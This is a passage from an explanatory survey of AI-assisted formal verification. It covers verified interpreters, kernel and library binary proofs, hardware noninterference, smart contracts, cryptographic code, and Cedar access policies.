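Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent failed to complete the verification in the same 30 minutes. When a Rocq proof fails, the agent sees what remains to be proved, whereas the Dafny run ended in solver timeouts that gave the agent little useful information. This supports de Moura's complaint that SMT solvers give poor feedback. But the comparison rests on one run with each tool, and Dafny had the highest success rate in the Vericoding results. GenDB-V also shows that agents can build much larger systems with a tool based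 on an SMT solver.

An interpreter for Python is harder to specify. Andrews and Zhang explain in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard implementation, does. In its October 2026 work with the company Theorem, Anthropic had an interpreter for a subset of Python written in Rust and verified with Verus. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

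The comparison tests the specification indirectly. The proof establishes that the interpreter follows its specification on every program in the subset, so if the specification allows only one result per program, any disagreement with CPython is either a fault in the specification or a deliberate departure. The proof and the tests find different mistakes. If a mistake in the interpreter affected one random program in ten million, 1.7 million tests would miss it about 84% of the time, but the proof would fail. If the same mistake were in the specification, the proof would succeed and only the tests could reveal it.

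CPython is also an imperfect standard. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove properties of it. A second agent had accepted 4,071 functions by November 2026, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. Anyone who verifies a new interpreter against CPython has to decide which of these behaviours to reproduce.

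### Translating C into Rust

Old C code presents the same problem, since the only complete description of what it should do is often the code itself. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification used language models to rewrite part of the Linux kernel in safe Rust and prove properties of the result. The original code reads the descriptions that webcams and other video devices send when plugged in. It had a buffer overflow in 2008 and an out-of-bounds write in 2024 that attackers used to unlock phones.

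The team first copied the C code out of the kernel unchanged. The code makes two passes. The first counts items to decide how much memory to reserve, and the second writes them. The 2024 flaw arose because the second pass could write more than the first had counted. If the team had simplified the code by giving it an oversized buffer, the flaw could not have occurred, and proving its absence would have been worthless.

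Next, a fuzzer fed the same inputs to the C and Rust versions. One early difference arose because the team had compiled the C without an option the kernel uses, which changed how multiplication overflow was handled. After the team corrected this, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs, but both still contained a multiplication error. The multiplication computes the size of a video frame from its width, height and colour depth. The product can wrap round, so a malicious device can make the recorded size far too small or even zero. Comparing the versions could not reveal an error they shared, and the team noticed it only when they looked at the value itself. The error does not lead to an out-of-bounds write, because later code takes its limits from the memory actually reserved.

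For the proof, the team translated the Rust into Lean with two tools, Charon and Aeneas. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that Charon first reduces Rust to a simpler language with explicit types. The team then stated two properties:

- On every input, the code returns normally, stops in a controlled way or runs forever, but never has undefined behaviour, the kind of error that allows memory corruption in C. The team has proved this, though much of it holds for any program in safe Rust.
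- On well-formed input, the code never panics, which is Rust's term for a controlled stop. This is the more demanding property, because a version that panicked on every webcam would satisfy the first one.

As of August 2026, the proof of the second property was incomplete. The team had proved its core, that the first pass never counts fewer items than the second pass writes, and had reduced the rest to four smaller statements.

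AI provers wrote many of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. One of the provers, Aleph, found a counterexample to the team's first version of the counting statement, which had looked obviously true. In the counterexample, a running total grew without limit and overflowed. The team corrected the statement by adding limits that well-formed input always meets.

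## Proving properties of existing compiled programs

Nobody will ever rewrite most of today's software in Rust or Rocq, but researchers can compile a program unchanged and prove properties of the resulting machine code. The processor runs only the machine code, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler or on a model of the source language. Such proofs used to be too laborious for all but small programs, because they must account for every instruction, register and memory address. In autumn 2026, three groups published proofs of this kind, written largely by AI systems, for 123 open-source libraries, an operating-system kernel, and a Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

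### What the compiler can change

Suppose a programmer stores the header function's two numbers as signed 32-bit integers, rejects negative ones, and then tries to catch a sum that wraps:

```c
if (off + len < off) return -1;
```

This check looks sensible because a wrapped sum would be negative. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption, the sum of two non-negative numbers is never smaller than either of them, so the compiler may delete the check. A verifier with an accurate model of C would flag the addition. A verifier that assumed wrapping would accept the program even if the compiler had removed the check from the binary.

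Compilers also have bugs, such as the one Claude found in the Rust compiler, and build options can change what a program does. A proof about the finished binary avoids these problems. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one framework can then handle programs from many compilers and languages, including hand-written machine code.

Another way to avoid the compiler is to write assembly directly. A research note from zkSecurity, a security company, describes AI agents that do this for RISC-V and prove the code correct in Lean. The programs run on virtual machines that produce a cryptographic proof of each result. If a program has a bug, investigators may have only a few meaningless-looking numbers to work from, so ruling out bugs beforehand is worth a lot of effort.

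### Modelling the machine

A proof about a binary needs a mathematical description of the processor's instructions. On RISC-V, a compiler might translate the agent's original check, which rejects the file if off + len > n, as follows:

```
addw  a6, a4, a5     # add off and len, keeping the low 32 bits
slli  a6, a6, 32     # these two lines clear the
srli  a6, a6, 32     #   upper half of the register
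bltu  a1, a6, fail   # fail if n is less than the sum
```

The RISC-V standard defines `addw` to discard any carry, so with off = 2³² − 16 and len = 32, the result is 16 and the check passes. At the source level, a person or tool had to decide whether the addition wraps. In the compiled program, the instruction's definition determines this, and many projects can share that definition. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has adopted a formal definition written in the Sail language.

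The model must also include memory, which is a table of numbered bytes, and system calls, the operating-system services that programs use to read input, obtain memory and exit. The model must allow everything that the real system might do. For instance, Linux may return fewer bytes than a program asked to read, so a model in which every read is complete would hide bugs in programs that don't handle partial reads. An operating-system kernel has no such services to call, so a proof about one needs a model of disks, timers and interrupts instead.

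Most such models assume that the processor works as specified. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in LAPSE, a framework for proofs about native code. It translates a binary into a form in which hardware faults can occur, and a proof in Rocq must then hold for every fault of the kinds the user chooses.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes open-source libraries, using small test programs that pass generated bytes to a library. A test for the header function might be:

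```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t out[1000];
    copy_field(data, size, out, sizeof out);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, kept such tests but replaced the fuzzing with proof. Each test became a theorem of this form:

for every input x under 64 MB: the compiled program, run on x, exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit is one without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorem would be false for the agent's original header function.

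Because the fuzz test existed before the proof, an AI system has no chance to weaken the requirement while drafting it. However, the theorem has the same limits as the test. The test above always supplies a 1,000-byte buffer and the correct value of cap, so the theorem would not cover a program that passed the wrong value. The test also ignores the return value, so a function that rejected every file would pass. A test with assertions gives a stronger theorem. For example, if the test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, the theorem is that the library restores every input under 64 MB.

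Memory-safety errors are hard to define for a binary because it does not record where one C buffer ends and the next begins. If a program reads one byte past the end of a buffer, the processor normally returns whatever is there and continues. Fuzzers usually catch such reads with a sanitizer, a compiler option that adds code to stop the program at an invalid access. A proof about a binary compiled without a sanitizer needs its own definition of which bytes the program may access, so anyone relying on the proof should check how its specification defines a memory-safety error.

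### The 123 libraries

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points, or fuzz tests, in 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks and that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Each program is a single-threaded RISC-V binary with a fixed amount of memory. It is statically linked, so one file contains the test, the library and the standard C library. The proofs rely on a model of how Linux handles system calls.

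*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. That is about 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the whole project at a billion lines. That figure may include more than the finished library proofs, since 239 binaries at 600,000 lines each would need about 143 million lines, which is much closer to Smith's figure.

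When a theorem was false, trying to prove it could reveal why. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files (CVE-2026-56132). OSS-Fuzz had been testing these libraries automatically, and Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years. Finding these bugs is probably the most useful result so far, since a bug in the C code usually affects every processor the library runs on.

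When Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem applies to the fixed version, so people running an older release get no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the trusted components and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove. The 239 are therefore the successes from a larger number of attempts.

The theorems do not cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call, or inputs of 64 MB and above. For instance, a 32-bit counter that goes up once per input byte wraps only after 4.3 billion bytes, so the theorems would not cover a bug that depended on this. OpenNET also lists threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as remaining risks. The theorems do not cover secrecy either, since a program can send a password to the wrong person and still exit normally.

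In the same project, which also produced the verified Python interpreter, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. This is a much stronger property than the absence of crashes, and proving it required an independent description of the right answer. Most libraries have no such precise description, but many have a fuzz test.

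### The xv6 kernel

An operating-system kernel runs on several processor cores at once, and devices can interrupt it at any moment, whereas a fuzz test exercises one library in one thread. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions, and its designers did not write it with verification in mind. Zeldovich also worked on the library proofs, so the two projects are not fully independent.

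Their framework, MachCSL, combines the Sail definition of a RISC-V core with the researchers' own model of shared memory, serial ports, a disk controller and an interrupt controller. Eight cores start with the exact bytes of the compiled kernel in memory, and the disk starts with the exact bytes that the build produced. The cores and devices can take steps in any order. These steps are smaller than instructions, so one core can change a table of memory addresses while another is partway through a lookup in it. The power can fail between any two steps. After a restart, the disk keeps its contents and the memory starts afresh.

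#### How the proof handles a lock

Suppose two cores both execute `count++`, which compiles to a load, an addition and a store. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6, and one increment disappears. Kernels prevent this with a lock, a word of memory that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. To take the lock, a core uses a single instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, the core tries again.

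A proof that considered every order of steps on eight cores would be unmanageable. MachCSL instead uses concurrent separation logic, in which the proof about a piece of code must own a memory location before the code can use it. No two proofs can have exclusive ownership of the same location at once. A lock that protects `count` has an invariant that holds at every instant:

(lock = 0 and the lock owns count) or lock = 1

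When the core's instruction returns 0, the lock has just changed from 0 to 1. The invariant no longer requires the lock to own `count`, so the core's proof can take ownership. The proof can then treat `count++` as though no other core existed. Before the core sets the lock back to 0, its proof must return ownership of `count` to the lock, or the invariant would be false.

A processor executes one instruction after another until the power goes off, and an interrupt can divert it at any time, so ordinary postconditions do not fit this setting. A function's specification in MachCSL therefore requires the caller to prove that the machine can safely continue from the state in which the function returns. A final theorem combines the local proofs into a statement about the hardware model alone, with no mention of ownership. This matters because a specification in separation logic can be vacuous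 in ways that are hard to see. For example, if a function's precondition required exclusive ownership of the same location twice, no caller could satisfy it.

#### What the console may print

The main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may only output "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the shell could not start the command. The theorem covers the kernel and seven programs, including the shell, and commands that combine these programs. If the user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, searching the file for the letter "a" must print "again".

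This short requirement rules out many bugs, because any mistake in memory management, disk access, locking or crash recovery that could change the output would make the theorem false. The user may also run an unverified program inside a sandbox. That program may print anything until the next restart, but it cannot damage the kernel, and it can change files only if it inherits access to them. If the user overwrites the shell, the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the console, although the kernel still preserves its own invariants.

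The console theorem is a safety property, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that xv6 does respond when run in an emulator, which is good evidence that the theorem is not vacuous, but there is still no proof of liveness, for example that every process eventually gets a turn. They did not prove noninterference either. A sandboxed program may print anything, so the theorem would still hold if the kernel gave the program memory containing another program's password and the program printed it.

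The model of shared memory also limits the theorem. It allows a core to see other cores' writes late and to perform its own reads out of order, but requires each core's writes to take effect in order. The RISC-V standard lets a processor reorder some writes, so the theorem does not apply to a chip that does this.

#### What people designed and what agents wrote

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned MachCSL in detail and were heavily involved in designing its layers, abstractions and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents, which ran in Claude Code, wrote the proofs and helped specify internal functions. People did not inspect the proofs. Delegating this work was fairly safe because Rocq checked the whole derivation of the console theorem.

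The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel source, compared with 23 for seL4. The whole project, including the framework, took 102 days. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel of similar length, though the two projects proved different things and the MIT team could build on much better tools. AI therefore reduced the human effort even though the proof was far longer. The design work still needed two experts in operating systems, and the project does not show that agents could have done it without them.

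The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the Sail definition of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. The Sail bug is a warning because the definition is part of the trusted computing base.

Proofs about a binary also need maintenance. A small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents could repair the broken proofs with little help. Doing this by hand after every build would have been impractical.

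### A Linux program on x86

RISC-V is a convenient target because its instruction set is small and has an official formal definition. x86 is much more complicated. Zellic, a security company, and V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof on 30 October. Leip believes this is the first published machine-checked proof that covers a whole run of a statically linked x86 Linux program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

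The library proofs used musl, a simpler C library. Before reaching `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, even a very simple program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. Glibc also chooses between versions of common functions according to the processor. Its start-up code calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The version for the processor in this proof has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The proof had to cover the longer version, although a programmer would expect both to do the same thing.

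The researchers built their model in Lean, using AI models with expert guidance. The proof covers execution from when Linux starts the program until it exits, including glibc's start-up, memory allocation, input and output. Under the theorem, every run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck before `main`, but the theorem restricts what the program may write in that case. As with xv6, a program that always failed at start-up would satisfy the theorem, so one has to run the program to see that it works.

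Leip assumes that the processor matches the one in the researchers' virtual machine, that Linux does not refuse the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The framework so far handles only single-threaded programs that load at a fixed address, whereas many Linux distributions now build programs to load at random addresses, which makes attacks harder. Leip describes the release as a research preview, with proofs about only a few binaries.

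### How close the proofs are to deployed software

Keles observes that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified". These three projects all checked real machine code but differ in almost every other respect.

| | 123 libraries | xv6 kernel | x86 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | Only permitted console output, and the kernel preserves its invariants | Every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way |
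| Model | RISC-V and Linux system calls, one thread, fixed memory | Eight RISC-V cores, devices and power failures | x86 and Linux system calls, one thread |
| Trusted computing base | Rocq's checker, the models of RISC-V and Linux | Rocq's checker, the Sail definition, the researchers' model of memory and devices | Lean's checker, the models of x86 and Linux |
| Distance from deployed machines | Widely used libraries, but in an unusual build | A teaching kernel, on processors that keep writes in order | A common processor family and C library, but one processor type and a fixed address |

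The library proofs have the widest reach but establish the weakest property. They also cover builds that few people use. Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc. A proof about one build may not hold for another, even when the source is identical. For example, C's `char` type is normally unsigned on RISC-V Linux and signed on x86 Linux. If a program stores an input byte in a `char` and uses it to index a 256-entry table, the byte 200 selects entry 200 on RISC-V. On x86 it selects entry −56, which lies before the start of the table, so the x86 program would have a memory error even though the RISC-V proof would succeed.

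The obvious remedy is to prove properties of the binary that people run. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) came closer to this in November with libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol for encrypted messages. It covers libsignal's unmodified code, compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most smartphones use. The properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

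AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean for these proofs, and a separate agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions, which is still a lot for people to review.

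## Hardware designs, smart contracts, cryptographic code and access policies

Much of the work in a proof about a Linux program deals with the program's surroundings, such as system calls and the C library. An artefact is easier to verify if the outside world can affect it only through a few known inputs, if it is written in a small language, and if people can say exactly what it must do. Circuits, smart contracts, cryptographic routines and access policies each have some of these advantages.

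### Hardware designs

Engineers describe a digital circuit by defining how every register's next value depends on the current register values and the inputs at each clock tick. The number of registers is fixed, so the circuit has finitely many states and a solver can in principle prove or refute any safety property, though in practice it may run out of time.

The natural security property for hardware is noninterference, which engineers check by self-composition, as they do for software. A solver must prove that two copies of the circuit, with the same public inputs but different secrets, have the same observable outputs at every clock cycle. The proof requires an invariant that every cycle preserves.

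Suppose each copy contains a counter and signals "done" when the counter reaches 10. If one counter is at 3 and the other at 9, neither copy signals "done", so the outputs agree, but they differ one tick later. "The outputs agree" is therefore not an invariant by itself, but adding "and the counters are equal" makes it one, provided the counters do not depend on the secret. A real design has thousands of registers, and the solver has to find which of these equalities the proof needs.

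*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read a hardware design and suggest which registers should match in two copies of it. The solver must then prove the suggested equalities together with the original property, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a leaky circuit pass. One test used Ibex, a small open-source processor, running a fixed constant-time program. It checked whether the value of a word in memory could affect when and where the processor accessed memory. The solver alone had not produced an answer after 12 hours, but with the model's equalities it finished in 55.8 seconds.

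The model can also propose replacing a complicated part of the circuit with a simpler one during the proof. Security chips often store a secret bit s as two random-looking bits whose exclusive-or is s, so that measuring either one reveals nothing. Multiplying numbers in this form takes intricate logic, but the proof may only need the output bits to combine to the right product. The solver first proves that the real multiplier's output bits do so. It then checks the rest of the circuit with the multiplier replaced by a stand-in that may output any bits that combine to the right product. These include every output the real multiplier can produce, so the proof also holds for the real circuit. In a case based on the OpenTitan security chip, this kind of replacement cut the solver's time from 1,224 seconds to about two.

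The model writes the files that set up these proofs, and a mistake in them could make a proof succeed vacuously. A separate program therefore rejects any new assumption or change to the property. The system also plants a leak in the design and requires the solver to find it. If the model has proposed a simpler part, the system substitutes a false description of it, which the solver must refute.

All nine test cases ended in accepted proofs, usually after one to four attempts by the model, each taking about 25 seconds. People still chose the secret, the observable outputs and the assumptions, and the vacuity checks cannot establish whether those choices were good. The Ibex proof, for example, does not cover power consumption. People also designed the circuits, so the experiment tested AI-written proof steps rather than AI-written circuits.

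### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers digital money. Anyone can call it, and thefts are irreversible. On Ethereum, the largest smart contract platform, transactions take effect one at a time, and if one fails, its changes to contracts are undone. A proof therefore does not have to account for threads, interrupts or half-finished updates.

For a contract that issues a currency, the obvious property is conservation of funds. After every transaction that neither creates nor destroys coins:

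the sum of all balances = the total supply

In 2018 an attacker broke this rule in the BeautyChain token. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about $900 million. The token had a function that paid the same amount to each of several receivers. It multiplied the amount by the number of receivers and checked that the sender had that much. Ethereum's numbers have 256 bits, so with two receivers and an amount of 2²⁵⁵, the product wraps to zero. The check passes, the sender pays nothing, and each receiver gains 2²⁵⁵ coins.

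The sum in the invariant must use ordinary whole numbers, as in the specification of the header function. The attack adds exactly 2²⁵⁶ coins, so a sum that wraps at 2²⁵⁶ would not change, and the invariant would still hold despite the theft.

A contract can also check an invariant as it runs and cancel any transaction that breaks it. Adding up every balance each time would cost too much, so the repaired BeautyChain function only checks that the amount is at most 2²⁵⁶ − 1 divided by the number of receivers. Bobadilla and colleagues wrote such checks for 28 real attacks on Ethereum contracts, and every attack failed when replayed. They also replayed 108,637 transactions from before the attacks, and the checks left 98.3% unchanged and altered the outcome of 1.4%.

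The researchers knew how each attack worked and allowed themselves up to eight hours per invariant, so the result shows that a suitable invariant existed in each case, but not that the developers would have thought of it. Three automatic tools for generating invariants found only 2 of the 28. Conservation of funds would also have been too narrow a specification, since only six of the invariants were of that kind. Eight concerned prices, which often come from outside the contract. An attacker may distort a price with a large trade and then exploit a contract that relies on it, so the contract's specification has to define which prices are plausible.

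AI agents have done much better at proofs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), agents proved in Lean that the compiled code of 35 contracts does only what a high-level model of each contract allows. The contracts were already in use and include core parts of Uniswap, Compound and other financial services. Several proofs needed only the initial prompt, and the others needed a few human inputs. If someone also proves that the model conserves funds, the compiled contract conserves them too. The same method would apply to a contract newly written by an AI system. It would not prevent an attack if the model itself relied on a price that an attacker could distort.

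#### A property of a whole blockchain

The software that runs a blockchain is harder to verify than a single contract. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. Monad accepts transactions before it has executed the latest blocks, so it relies on balances from three blocks earlier. To make this safe, the design reserves 10 coins in each account for fees.

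Category Labs found a flaw in the first version of the design while modelling it in Rocq, before anyone had written the code. A transaction could not spend its sender's reserve, but it could spend the reserves of other accounts. Bob could send a transaction that triggered code on Alice's account and emptied it. If the network had already accepted a transaction from Alice, she could no longer pay its fee, and the whole chain would stop.

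A later bug was in the C++ code, which the design proof did not cover. Monad runs transactions in parallel and reruns any that relied on outdated information. The new check read a balance without recording that the transaction depended on it, so Monad did not rerun the transaction when it needed to, and a node on the test network crashed. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed this bug when asked to review the code. Given a formal specification of the function, it first produced an invalid proof sketch, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample.

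Category Labs now asks its agents for counterexamples before proofs, because agents have spent days trying to prove false statements.

### Cryptographic code

Verifying cryptographic code involves three separate questions: whether the code computes what the algorithm defines, whether it runs in constant time, and whether the scheme itself is secure. For instance, a function that compares a message's authentication code with the correct one byte by byte, stopping at the first difference, returns the right answer, but its running time reveals how many bytes an attacker has guessed correctly. A constant-time version would still offer little protection if the scheme were easy to break.

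A program can also misuse a sound library. The encryption schemes AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 need a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. They combine each message m with a stream k that depends on the key and the nonce. If two messages share a nonce, then

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. An eavesdropper can therefore compute how the two messages differ without knowing the key. The program still decrypts both correctly, so functional tests pass. Rust's compiler checks the length of a nonce but not whether the program has used it before.

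For *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for 240 programs that use these two schemes. Only 56 compiled, often because the models called functions that do not exist. Their own analyser flagged 32 of the 56 (57%). All 32 used `unwrap`, which crashes the program if an operation fails, so an attacker might be able to stop a service by sending a malformed message. Only two had critical flaws. One contained a fixed key, and the other reused a nonce. The second program encrypted the same message both times, but a developer who copied the pattern for different messages would expose them.

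These models are far behind current ones. The researchers took ten samples per prompt with the models set to give their most predictable output, so many of the 240 programs are probably near copies of one another. The analyser looks for patterns in the text, and a program it does not flag may still be insecure.

#### From Rust to Lean

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) addresses functional correctness in Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which produce short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. The pipeline translates Rust code into Lean and takes the specification from a Lean library of mathematical definitions where one exists. People and AI provers then write the proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

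One of the functions "folds" a polynomial to half its size. Any polynomial f can be split into its even and odd powers:

f(x) = g(x²) + x · h(x²)

For f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x² + 5x³, this gives g(y) = 7 + 3y and h(y) = 2 + 5y. The folded polynomial is g + βh, where β is a number that the protocol supplies. The code never sees g or h. It receives the values lo = f(x) and hi = f(−x) and computes

(lo + hi + β · (lo − hi) · x⁻¹) · 2⁻¹ mod p

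where p is a prime number. Since lo + hi is 2g(x²) and lo − hi is 2x · h(x²), the result is g(x²) + β · h(x²), as required.

The Lean proof shows that the code's result equals the library's definition of folding, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. It assumes that every input is below p and that p² fits in 64 bits. The specification comes from the mathematics, so it cannot contain a bug carried over from the code. But the translation tool could not handle the general function in Plonky3, so the team rewrote that function's mathematical core as a simpler function. They consider the two equivalent but have not proved this in Lean.

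The AI provers' contribution was modest. The team stated six theorems about a function that decides how far to fold in each round, and a prover called Aleph proved two of them, which establish that the result never exceeds a fixed maximum or the distance left to the target. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, although it would never fold anything. The other four theorems were still unproved in May 2026. The provers handled case distinctions and simple inequalities well, but people had to find loop invariants and choose the algebraic facts for the folding proof. This division of work was out of date by November, when the agents in *AlphaProof Code* had produced millions of lines of proof about Signal's library.

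The Lean translation describes only the results of the Rust code, not which branches it takes or which memory addresses it accesses, so checking for constant-time execution requires a separate tool such as ct-verif. A library with verified parts can still have flaws in the code around them.

### Access policies

Many applications have access rules scattered through their code, where auditors struggle to find them. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., 2024) presents a small language for writing the rules separately. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses Cedar in its own products. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids certain requests, and a request succeeds if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. A schema lists the kinds of users, actions and data that the rules may refer to.

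Cedar has no general loops, and its rules have no side effects. A tool can therefore translate any set of valid rules into a formula that an SMT solver can, in theory, always decide. Rice's theorem does not apply, because it concerns languages that can express every computation. The translation is sound and complete, so the analysis misses no violations and raises no false alarms. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

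#### A rule about payments

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a mistake that is hard to see by reading. At one company, finance managers may make payments only in business hours. The invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is working on the corporate network. A language model might write:

```
permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
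when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

The exception for the corporate network was meant to remove only the need for approval, but here it also removes the limit on hours. A solver can find the mistake by checking whether every permitted payment takes place during business hours. It returns a counterexample, such as a payment at 3 a.m. from the corporate network. The correct policy has a single rule with the condition `context.businessHours && (resource.approved || context.corporateNetwork)`.

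A policy that refused every payment would also pass this check. A full specification therefore needs a ceiling, which contains every request the policy may allow, and a floor, which contains every request it must allow. In Cedar, both can be written as short policies, so the solver only has to compare one policy with another.

Zhou and colleagues tested models on 375 such tasks, with one attempt each and no feedback. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of cases but met all the floors and ceilings in only 33.6%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, met all the floors and ceilings in 46.9% of cases after training on similar tasks with feedback from the solver. AutoCedar, an AI-based system, produced the floors and ceilings, so some of the policies marked as wrong may have been reasonable readings of the request.

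#### Drafting policies from plain language

In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, which a person or another model approves. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings for the policy. A model then writes the policy, and whenever a check fails, it receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules.

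Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 tasks, each with a reference policy hidden from the system. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same access requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy met its floors and ceilings, but those bounds were wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. The study did not test whether human reviewers would have caught these errors.

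The schema can be wrong too. Suppose a musician wants to let her band download an unreleased album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every other band can download it as well. No later check would reveal this, because the floors and ceilings use the same schema.

AWS sells a similar service for controlling what AI agents may do. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a model drafts the policy from plain language, and an analyser looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or conflict with one another. For example, the analyser would reject a rule for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". These checks need no specification, but they would accept the faulty payment policy because that policy allows some requests and refuses others.

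The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analyser reports that the new policy is more permissive, although the extra condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. This is a convenient way to review a change made by an AI system, because the reviewer can start with what the change newly allows. AWS also applies automated reasoning to its cloud customers' access policies and network configurations.

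#### What Cedar's guarantee depends on

The analyser could itself contain mistakes. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five of the analyses AWS uses are correct, assuming that the SMT solver is. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation during development. Once the general framework existed, modelling and proving the five analyses took one working day. The analyses found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications. The engine that grants or refuses requests in practice is a separate Rust program, which its developers compare with the Lean model by random testing rather than proof (*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, 2026).

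The engine also depends on the data it receives being correct. In AWS's discount rules for agents, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the agent cannot alter, but the agent supplies the number of items. A policy can limit that number but cannot verify that the customer requested it.

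## Confining code and agents that have not been verified

Verifying each artefact separately is impractical when new code keeps arriving from strangers, or when each action an AI agent chooses depends on the result of the last one. The alternative is to limit what any artefact can do and prove that the limit works. One proof then covers every program or agent subject to the limit, including malicious ones.

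### Proof-carrying code

An early mechanism of this kind still requires a proof for each program, but the program's supplier has to find it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating-system kernel to run users' small programs without risk to itself. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, added theorems showing that their method is sound, and used it to let programs in the language ML call untrusted machine code safely. The method has four steps:

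1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This includes a precondition and a procedure that turns any program into a formula, which is true only if the program is safe.
2. The supplier compiles the program, computes its formula, proves it, and sends the machine code and the proof together.
3. The recipient computes the formula again from the machine code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
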